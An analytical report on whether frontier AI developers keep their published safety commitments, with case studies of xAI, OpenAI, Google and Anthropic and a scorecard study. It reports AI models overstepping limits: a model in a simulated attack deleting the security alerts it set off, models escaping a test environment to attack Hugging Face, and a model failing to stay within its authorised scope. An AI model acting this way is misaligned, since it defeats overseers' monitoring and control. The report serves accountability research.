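# Operational credibility in AI safety organisations: checking stated commitments against practice

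## What it means to be credible on safety

An organisation has operational credibility on safety when other people have good reason to believe that its practice matches its statements. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, publish statements about how they will handle the dangers of those models, including tests they will run, safeguards they will add and conditions under which they would stop. Nearly all of the work behind these statements happens out of public view. The definition also applies to the firms and nonprofits that test AI models or campaign about them, since they make promises too.

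One of the strongest promises dates from May 2024, when sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds (AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

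Suppose one of the sixteen releases a new model and says it has kept this promise. To believe it, an outsider would need to know where the company set its threshold, and whether the threshold was precise enough for a test to show that a model had crossed it. She would need the test results, and some reason to think that the testers tried hard to elicit dangerous abilities and tested the same model that customers received. She would also need to know who compared the results with the threshold, and whether that person had the power to stop the release. Even with all this, the promise is hard to check because it constrains the company only in a case that may never arise, and if the company keeps it by abandoning a model, the public has nothing to examine. An outsider can hardly distinguish a developer that has never come near its threshold from one that crossed it without checking.

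### Credibility, good intentions and good promises

The belief has to rest on evidence about what the organisation does. Someone who trusts a developer because she admires its founder may turn out to be right, but she had no grounds. The same goes for someone who assumes that every company lies. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asked for confidence in proportion to the available evidence, and warned against blind rejection as well as blind trust. They drew a comparison with flying. Passengers do not trust an aircraft because its manufacturer runs a publicity campaign about safety; they rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it. (A footnote concedes that recent crashes show how even that arrangement can fail.)

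Credibility on safety is different from good intentions and from reputation. A team can sincerely intend to run a test before launch and then run out of time. A company can earn a good reputation through its research or products, and people may then trust its promises even though nobody has checked them.

Credibility is also separate from the quality of the promise. A company that has promised only to "consider" outside testing can keep its word by holding one short meeting. Another company might promise to halt at a well-chosen danger threshold, build most of what that requires, and skip one test in ten. The first company is more credible, but it may well be more dangerous. Rewarding companies only for consistency therefore gives them a reason to promise less. An assessment of credibility also needs to consider whether the promise would be enough if the company kept it.

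### What the companies have promised

The first broad set of promises came through the White House. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies followed in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

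In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies committed to red-teaming their models (having people attack them to find failures), protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publishing reports on new models. They also committed to sharing information about risks, studying harms to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The text contains no penalty for a company that falls short. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

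At Seoul the signatories went further and promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. A safety framework sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Some companies had begun publishing these documents in September 2023, after the nonprofit METR introduced the idea earlier that year. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025.

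Most of these frameworks follow the same sequence. The developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger protection, and tests its models against them. As a model approaches or reaches a threshold, the developer tightens security against theft and adds barriers to misuse. If the safeguards fall short, it holds the model back. METR found that nine of the twelve companies had set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical danger, for example, when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021.

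A framework is a developer's standing policy. The system card, which the developer publishes with a particular model, reports that model's tests and safeguards. Much outside checking consists of comparing the two documents, which has an obvious weakness because the same company wrote both.

### The parts of a checkable commitment

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers alter their frameworks, counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Many such commitments give an outsider nothing to check. To check a commitment, an outsider needs to know who acts, what event triggers the action, what the action is, when it must happen, what evidence it leaves behind and what follows if the company fails. Zhu gives a similar list of the ways in which a commitment can change: its scope, its trigger, the actor,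 the strength of the obligation, how much the company discloses, and the consequence.

In the White House commitments, the companies' undertaking to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" is easier to check than their statement that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to several other aims.

| Part of the commitment | Reports on new models | General support for safety work |
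|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| Trigger | A significant public release of a model beyond the current frontier | None |
| Action | Publish the safety evaluations, the main limitations, the effects on society and the results of adversarial tests | Empower safety teams, advance research and privacy, protect children |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Evidence left behind | The report | None |
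| Consequence of failure | None | None |

Anyone can test a company's promise to publish a report by checking whether the report exists. A general promise about safety is harder to test. Unless the company dissolved its safety teams, no finding could show that it had broken the promise, and even then it could cite its research in its defence.

The reporting promise sets no deadline, so a report that comes out months after the model would arguably satisfy it. Its scope is also unclear. The commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models released at the time. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the promise covers a great many later models, but if it moves as new models are released, a company owes a report only when it takes the lead. A company that wanted to avoid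 reporting would choose the second reading, and could do so in good faith.

The wording of a commitment matters as much as its structure. In the frameworks that METR excerpted, OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and Amazon wrote that it will apply "appropriate safeguards". Both commitments are firm, but their standards are open to interpretation. xAI did the reverse, with quantitative thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A number is of little use to an outsider checking a company's practice if the company never promised to act on it.

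Microsoft defended the qualitative thresholds in its framework by arguing that understanding of the risks it covers is still at an early stage and that different models need different treatment. This is a fair argument for qualitative thresholds, because a precise measure can turn out to measure the wrong thing. It is a much weaker reason for being vague about who decides, when they decide and what record they keep, because none of these depends on the state of the science.

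### Four kinds of gap

A gap is a difference between what an organisation has publicly committed to and what it does. Gaps can arise in four ways, and the Seoul promise can illustrate each.

In the clearest case, a company ignores the commitment by releasing a model that exceeded the threshold in its own tests, even though no adequate safeguard exists. To establish this, an investigator needs the test result, the state of the safeguards and the release date.

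A company can instead reinterpret the commitment without changing its wording. Managers might decide that letting their own staff use a dangerous model does not count as deploying it, or that a filter which stops most attacks keeps the risk low enough. The Seoul text makes this possible because it leaves signatories to assess for themselves whether the remaining risk stays below the threshold. Without access to the company's reasoning, an outsider can rarely tell a self-serving reading from an honest judgement.

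Companies also rewrite commitments. The Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approach if they explain the changes publicly, and some changes are improvements because the science is young. Others remove the part that made the commitment testable. Google DeepMind once tied a threshold to AI that substantially accelerates research, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that a later version compares only with "historical rates". After such a revision, a company's practice may match its commitment again, and anyone who checks only the current document will find nothing wrong.

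Finally, outsiders may have no way to check. The Seoul signatories can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, although they should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outside parties help assess whether they follow their frameworks, and a signatory can keep that promise by saying that none do. A company that outsiders can't check may be keeping its commitments exactly, but it gains no credibility from doing so, because nobody else has grounds to believe it is.

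### Why talk alone persuades little

Economists have a standard account of when a statement about oneself should change anyone's mind. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Suppose a weak worker produces 1 and a strong worker produces 2, and employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Schooling teaches nothing useful, and each unit costs the weak worker 1 and the strong worker ½.

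The weak worker does better without schooling when 2 − *y* < 1, or when *y* is above 1. The strong worker does better with it when 2 − *y*/2 > 1, or when *y* is below 2. So for any requirement between 1 and 2, only the strong worker enrols, and employers can infer productivity from the diploma. They can do so only because schooling costs the strong worker less.

A published safety promise does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one, because either can easily write one. Once every major developer has a safety framework, having one doesn't distinguish them either. High spending is also weak evidence, since a rich but careless company can afford a large safety team. Opening internal test records to an outside examiner is closer to what Spence meant by a signal. It takes staff time and puts trade secrets at some risk for a company that has kept its promises, but it exposes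 a company that has broken them.

The consequences of breaking a promise depend on whether someone can find out, which is why Brundage and colleagues built their 2020 report around verifiable claims. They defined these as falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. At the time, many technology companies were adopting ethics principles, and critics called the result "ethics washing" because outsiders could not tell whether the principles had any effect.

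A method borrowed from safety engineering divides the case for safety into a claim, evidence and an argument linking the two. For example, a developer might claim that it has released no model above its threshold without the promised safeguards. The evidence might be test scores, security records and dates. The argument would be that the tests would have revealed the dangerous ability if the model had it, and that the tested version is the one on sale. A company can publish many test scores without making this argument.

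Verification also matters between competitors. A developer that would like to take more care may still cut corners if it suspects its rivals are doing so. Brundage and colleagues saw the same problem in arms control, where states that cannot observe each other may assume cheating and begin to cheat themselves. They argued that arms control agreements do better when there is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, when states can confirm each other's compliance, and when only a few states need to take part. There are only a few frontier developers, but many of their commitments lack clear lines and ways to confirm compliance.

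Proponents of this approach admit that it has limits. Some important claims cannot be verified, and an organisation that proves every claim it makes can still hold bad values or give the people it harms no recourse. Publishing more documents is not enough either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details about safety and security confidential, and that the rest often needs an expert to interpret. It concludes that independent examiners should see the confidential material and report on it, because companies that check "their own homework" have a poor record in other industries.

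### Why gaps arise

Sociologists have two long-standing explanations of how gaps between an organisation's stated commitments and its practice can arise without anyone lying. An investigator would expect to find different things under each.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation keeps its formal structure separate from its daily work. An organisation depends on outsiders for money, customers and permission to operate, and those outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have a safety department, a written policy and a review board. Adopting these brings support whether or not they improve the work, and they often get in its way. The organisation therefore displays the expected structure but lets staff work as the job requires. Goals become vague, inspection becomes a formality, and staff, who may be sincere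 and hard-working, trust one another instead of checking. A hospital run this way counts the patients it has treated but avoids asking how many it cured.

Decoupling theory fits frontier developers rather well. A developer needs both goodwill from governments and the public, which a safety framework brings, and customers, which early releases bring. If decoupling is happening, one would expect the developer to word its commitments loosely, be reluctant to accept close inspection, and spread good news about safety more widely than bad.

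Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, developed the idea of structural secrecy by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber seals between the booster segments. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for decisions and followed it consistently. She had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", but she "found something completely different", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle returned,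 the damage looked more like an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this drift the normalisation of deviance.

Structural secrecy is the part of her explanation that covers how specialisation divides knowledge along with work. In Zhu's summary, no part of the organisation can see the sum of the organisation's deviations. At an AI developer, one team may write the framework, a second test the model, a third keep training it after the tests, and a fourth set the launch date. Each team can do its job properly while the company breaks a promise, and a spokesperson can then sincerely affirm that promise.

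Replacing the people involved does not fix this. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, after foam debris from the fuel tank had damaged its wing, investigators learned that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that managers had come to accept it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked for satellite images of the damage, and management refused. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) found that the causes were analogous to those of the Challenger accident, although the people had changed. She had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her earlier book.

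Structural secrecy and decoupling predict different patterns of omission in a company's account of itself. Under structural secrecy, the account leaves out whatever its writers did not know about, including improvements, so the omissions should show no consistent direction. Unfavourable changes should be less visible than favourable ones under decoupling. Zhu used this difference to test the theories on revisions of safety frameworks.

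Silos and decoupling also call for different remedies. If knowledge is stuck in silos, a company can assign someone to look across them, and it should welcome what that person finds. If what the company says is decoupled from what it does, a new internal office may also be just for show, so the check has to come from people the company does not control. Even if the omissions lean towards good news, that does not show intent. As Zhu points out, the people who write up a revision may just be championing the measures they added.

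## Documented cases in which companies kept or departed from their commitments

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded in early 2024, made several of the recent accusations that an AI developer broke a safety promise. It tracks changes to companies' safety policies, and alleged violations of them, on its website, Watchtower. In the cases it has published, the group takes a commitment from a developer's safety framework, looks for a release that should trigger it, and reads the system card to see whether the company took the promised step. If the card doesn't make this clear, the group asks the company.

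Anyone can repeat this comparison because it needs no inside access. It can therefore detect only departures that show up in public documents, and the group has little to compare when a company publishes little.

The Midas Project is also openly a campaign group. At its launch, Johnston (2024) wrote in *Announcing The Midas Project* that it would use "public advocacy" to push companies towards stronger self-governance, and opened a campaign against Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents. The group depends on donations, and when it finds a company backtracking, it tries to mobilise employees and customers until the company gives way. It has much more reason to look for broken promises than to list kept ones, so its list of cases can't be used to estimate how often companies break their commitments. Readers can still check each accusation against the documents, and a few of the group's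 details need correcting.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The simplest case concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI made releasing a model conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK," a test of honesty under pressure. Testers ask a model a question neutrally, then give it a reason to answer differently, and count how often it contradicts its neutral answer.

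About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. It had scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* in The Midas Project's newsletter. Drew had already reported the violation in The Information in autumn 2025, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, crediting another watchdog, AI Lab Watch.

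xAI did not hide the result. In the model card it argued that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4. The critic behind *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* replied that xAI had made no exception for a model's purpose or ability. Gallagher went further and argued that a coding agent, which acts on computers by itself, is a worse place for dishonesty than a chatbot.

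xAI had one better defence available, since the phrase "may utilize" in its framework could make the whole document optional. But xAI (2025) called the MASK limit its acceptance criterion for deployment, and a criterion that the company may ignore whenever it likes is hardly a criterion.

So the text ruled out the release, and xAI chose to go ahead. That does not show the release was dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* dismissed MASK as having "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a powerful model pursues aims its developer never intended. If that is right, the promise xAI broke protected against very little. Even so, xAI could have announced a different limit before the release and explained why.

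Gallagher makes a slip when she writes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". A model that is honest 49% of the time would be dishonest about 51% of the time, which would exceed xAI's limit. Her point that xAI only just met this limit holds only if 49% was the dishonesty rate.

In a draft framework dated 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version within three months, but the update took six months.

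### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The dispute since then has been over which safeguards this meant.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards the company would require for a model with High cyber capability. They include protection against misuse for external deployment, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The second requirement addresses the worry that a model working inside OpenAI might sabotage research or copy itself outside the company.

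In the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other danger, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

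For the launch, OpenAI protected against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations automatically, and asking some heavy users to verify their identity. It did less to protect against misalignment. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but asynchronously, and it conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a safeguards report on internal deployment.

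OpenAI explained in a note in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and might give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in future versions.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore a California law, in force since January 2026, that obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that having read the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", the spokesperson said, on the basis of proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts,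 including the company's Safety Advisory Group. These replies come from Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. (Fortune later changed the headline on that story to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.)

The critics' reading is more natural than OpenAI's. OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the column on risk and treated it as a condition on the column of safeguards. That reading is possible, since a safeguard exists to deal with a risk. But OpenAI wrote other conditions directly into its list of safeguards, requiring one set for external deployment and another for large-scale internal deployment. If its drafters had wanted autonomy to be a condition too, they could have added it there.

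Both sides can cite a second table in the framework. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. Critics can read this as a general rule, but OpenAI can answer that the table lists responses to long-range autonomy, so the rule applies only to models with that capability.

OpenAI could also have satisfied the stricter reading by writing a safeguards report that claimed "Lack of Autonomous Capability" and having the Safety Advisory Group judge the evidence. Its framework listed that claim among those a company might use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm.

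That evidence was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. In OpenAI's favour, the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks. But the model succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of these simulations, the model found a key in a log, used the key to reach the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off.

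Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model rarely deceived covertly. Apollo also scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's defence rested largely on the model's inability to do harm, and Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

The accusation needs two corrections. Nolan describes the missing safeguards as due before deployment, but the framework requires them for large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the requirement did not depend on the public launch. OpenAI also said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. The accusation still stands after these corrections, because OpenAI did not claim that its internal use was small or that applying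 the High label as a precaution reduced its obligations.

The public documents show that OpenAI lacked safeguards that the framework, read literally, required. They don't show what the framework's drafters meant in April 2025, though early drafts or minutes of the Safety Advisory Group might. It would matter whether staff had spent the winter preparing for the stricter reading and the narrower one first appeared a week before launch, or whether a drafter had already explained the condition in a 2025 note. The California Attorney General's office, which could demand such records, would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

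### Two later disputes over OpenAI's wording

The same framework was the subject of another dispute in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition of Critical, the level above High. Johnston agreed that a plain reading suggested this. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so the classification determined whether OpenAI should already have stopped work.

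Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. One break-in can't show that a model can defeat many systems, so the critics' case is stronger under the second criterion. That criterion still requires a judgement about whether the target was hardened and the strategy novel. In a later post on cyber capabilities, OpenAI maintained that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. Detailed logs of the attack would narrow this disagreement, but experts could still disagree about whether the strategy was novel.

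In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which provides for giving every new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. In September The Midas Project complained that it had found no such levels in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and that it had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach to severe risks. The group countered that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control.

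It is easy to confirm that the levels are missing, but OpenAI may have assigned them and kept them private, or it may never have assigned them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, described the commitment as one to publish the assessments. If that is right, OpenAI is in breach either way, but never assigning the levels would be much worse. OpenAI could quickly show which happened by releasing dated records.

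### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model reasons longer before answering. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The update appeared to qualify. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google called the release "a major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to selected researchers and businesses.

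The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is not entirely fair, because extra reasoning time can raise a score even when the underlying model stays the same. The previous version of Deep Think would be a better baseline. Still, Google's wording refers to performance, whatever its cause, so a large gain from longer reasoning would count.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for its Deep Think update. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". On 19 February, a week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The group concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model since the update, and that customers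 had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

Press reports support part of this. Swagath (2026) wrote in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* that the upgraded Deep Think "serves as the technical foundation" for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro, says it's better at complex problem-solving* reported that the "core intelligence" behind the update was apparently Gemini 3.1 Pro itself. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. But "core intelligence" is marketing language, and two models can share much of their training without being the same model.

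Google DeepMind's public list *Model cards* includes a card for an earlier reasoning mode, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so Google can't easily argue that such modes never need separate documentation.

The text required Google to evaluate the update if it was a material improvement, but the passage Gallagher quotes did not clearly require Google to publish the result before launch. If the additional evaluations were thorough and took place before 12 February, Google may have kept its promise in full but chosen not to show that it had. Information that Google has and the public lacks would settle the case: which version of the model customers used that week, when Google ran the extra tests, and what they covered.

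### OpenAI's 20% pledge

An older dispute concerns how much compute, the processing power that AI research runs on, OpenAI gave its "superalignment" team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. Research teams compete for compute, and outsiders could not measure how much this one received.

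Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman responded in general terms, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying it was committed to doing it.

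OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to alignment work over four years, but never published the total needed to calculate the promised amount. Because the pledge excluded compute acquired later, that amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule, and the four years run until July 2027. In principle, it could count alignment work by other teams and claim to have met the target.

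OpenAI committed in writing to a specific amount of computing power, but accounts from people who worked there suggest that it chose to use that computing power for other work. Internal allocation records would show how much the team received, and an outside accountant could check them without learning anything about the research.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Some commitments have been burdensome to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards at higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2025 the policy required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also had to apply these protections if it could not show that a model fell short of this threshold.

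In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, though it had not established that it had. It added filters that block dangerous biological and chemical answers, and tightened security against theft of the model's weights. The filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and the security measures slow down the staff.

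The policy required the safeguards once Anthropic had admitted its uncertainty, but that admission was a judgement, and the company could have avoided making it. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the policy, later said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. In May 2025, at least, the company chose the more burdensome option.

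The Midas Project's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised the standard Anthropic had met, arguing that the policy's risk thresholds were implausibly high and that last-minute changes had weakened it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and dropped its central promise to pause. The criticism is compatible with Anthropic having kept its commitment, since a company can activate safeguards on time after loosening the requirements for them. The public can confirm part of Anthropic's claim because users can see the filters at work, but only someone with access to the company's systems can test whether the security would stop a thief.

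### OpenAI's delays to Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's framework sets a stricter rule for the Critical level than for High. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded that Astra did. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" for several weeks while it strengthened its protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

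The framework required a halt, and OpenAI described a partial delay. These may be compatible, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same caution to Astra, the duty to halt would have begun with the preliminary evidence. To check whether OpenAI complied, an outsider would need a dated list of the training runs it stopped and the date it approved the new safeguards.

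OpenAI then shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model so close to launch is costly for a company competing for customers.

Whether the framework required OpenAI to hold back the model depends on OpenAI's own judgement. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, which is hard to argue when a model exceeds its instructions. But the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Ten months before the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague". A more permissive leadership could have found the safeguards sufficient and released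 the model under the same text. The group's written recommendation would show whether the leadership followed its advice or was more cautious than it advised.

### Which cases the public can settle

| Case | Kind of gap | What public evidence settles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Ignored commitment | The release exceeded the stated limit | Nothing needed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reinterpretation | OpenAI lacked the safeguards that the literal text required | What the drafters meant |
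| Google, Deep Think | No way to check, perhaps reinterpretation | Performance rose sharply | The model version, and the dates and scope of the tests |
| OpenAI, 20% of compute | No way to check, perhaps ignored | OpenAI dissolved the team within a year | Allocation records |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | None shown, though critics object to earlier rewriting | Anthropic activated the safeguards | Whether the security meets the standard |
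| OpenAI, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | None shown | OpenAI announced delays to Astra | What stopped and when, and the reasons behind each decision |

Only xAI's case is fully settled, because xAI published both a numerical commitment and a result that violated it. Google is harder to fault because its trigger is vaguer and nobody outside the company has seen its tests, although its customers may have had more reason to worry. Checking companies against public documents is therefore hardest on those that make precise commitments and report their failures.

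Avoiding the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been easier than resolving it. As The Midas Project argued, if the rule was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. Had OpenAI published a dated clarification, critics could have challenged the narrower rule on its merits while no launch depended on the answer.

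## Scoring companies from the public record

A case study can establish whether one company kept one promise, but not how the whole industry is doing. Scorecards cover more companies in less depth. Researchers take a fixed set of promises, look for the same evidence at every company, and turn what they find into numbers that readers can compare.

Earlier verdicts on the White House commitments were looser. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch judged that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders who reported flaws, but their schemes excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Stein-Perlman thought such schemes arguably complied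 because the wording was so vague, so any count of kept promises depends on how the commitments are interpreted.

### Turning a promise into a number

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the public record to score companies on all eight commitments, covering all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the White House text. The promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: security around the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

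The researchers wrote down what evidence would satisfy each indicator. They gathered what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, searching by hand and with an AI search tool. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had met the criterion and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

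The indicator on staff access, for example, draws on the White House text's call for "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The researchers gave credit only for evidence that a company restricted access to the weights themselves, so limits on access to data or code did not count.

| Company | What its documents described | Point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights | 1 |
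| Google | Access controls that admit only staff with a business need | 1 |
| Anthropic | Access-management tools, but no specific restriction on weights | 0 |
| Cohere | Limits on access to cloud infrastructure | 0 |
| Apple | Nothing relevant | 0 |

OpenAI earned a second point for building secure research environments that protect its weights. It missed the third because the researchers found no evidence of a programme for detecting insider threats, so it scored two out of three, or 67%, on weight security. Across all eight commitments it earned 25 points out of 30, or 83%, the highest score of any company.

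Scores depend a lot on how companies describe themselves. Anthropic may have restricted its weights as tightly as OpenAI did, but it did not document this in the required terms. Google's point looks generous by the same standard, since the recorded justification does not mention weights.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the final scores award about half of all possible points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, including OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic on the individual score sheets.

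### What the signatories disclosed

Companies scored an average of 52% in the revised version of the study and 53% in the first. Apple came last with 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for frontier safety. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 42.5%. The researchers suspect this is because the commitments suited the first group's business better.

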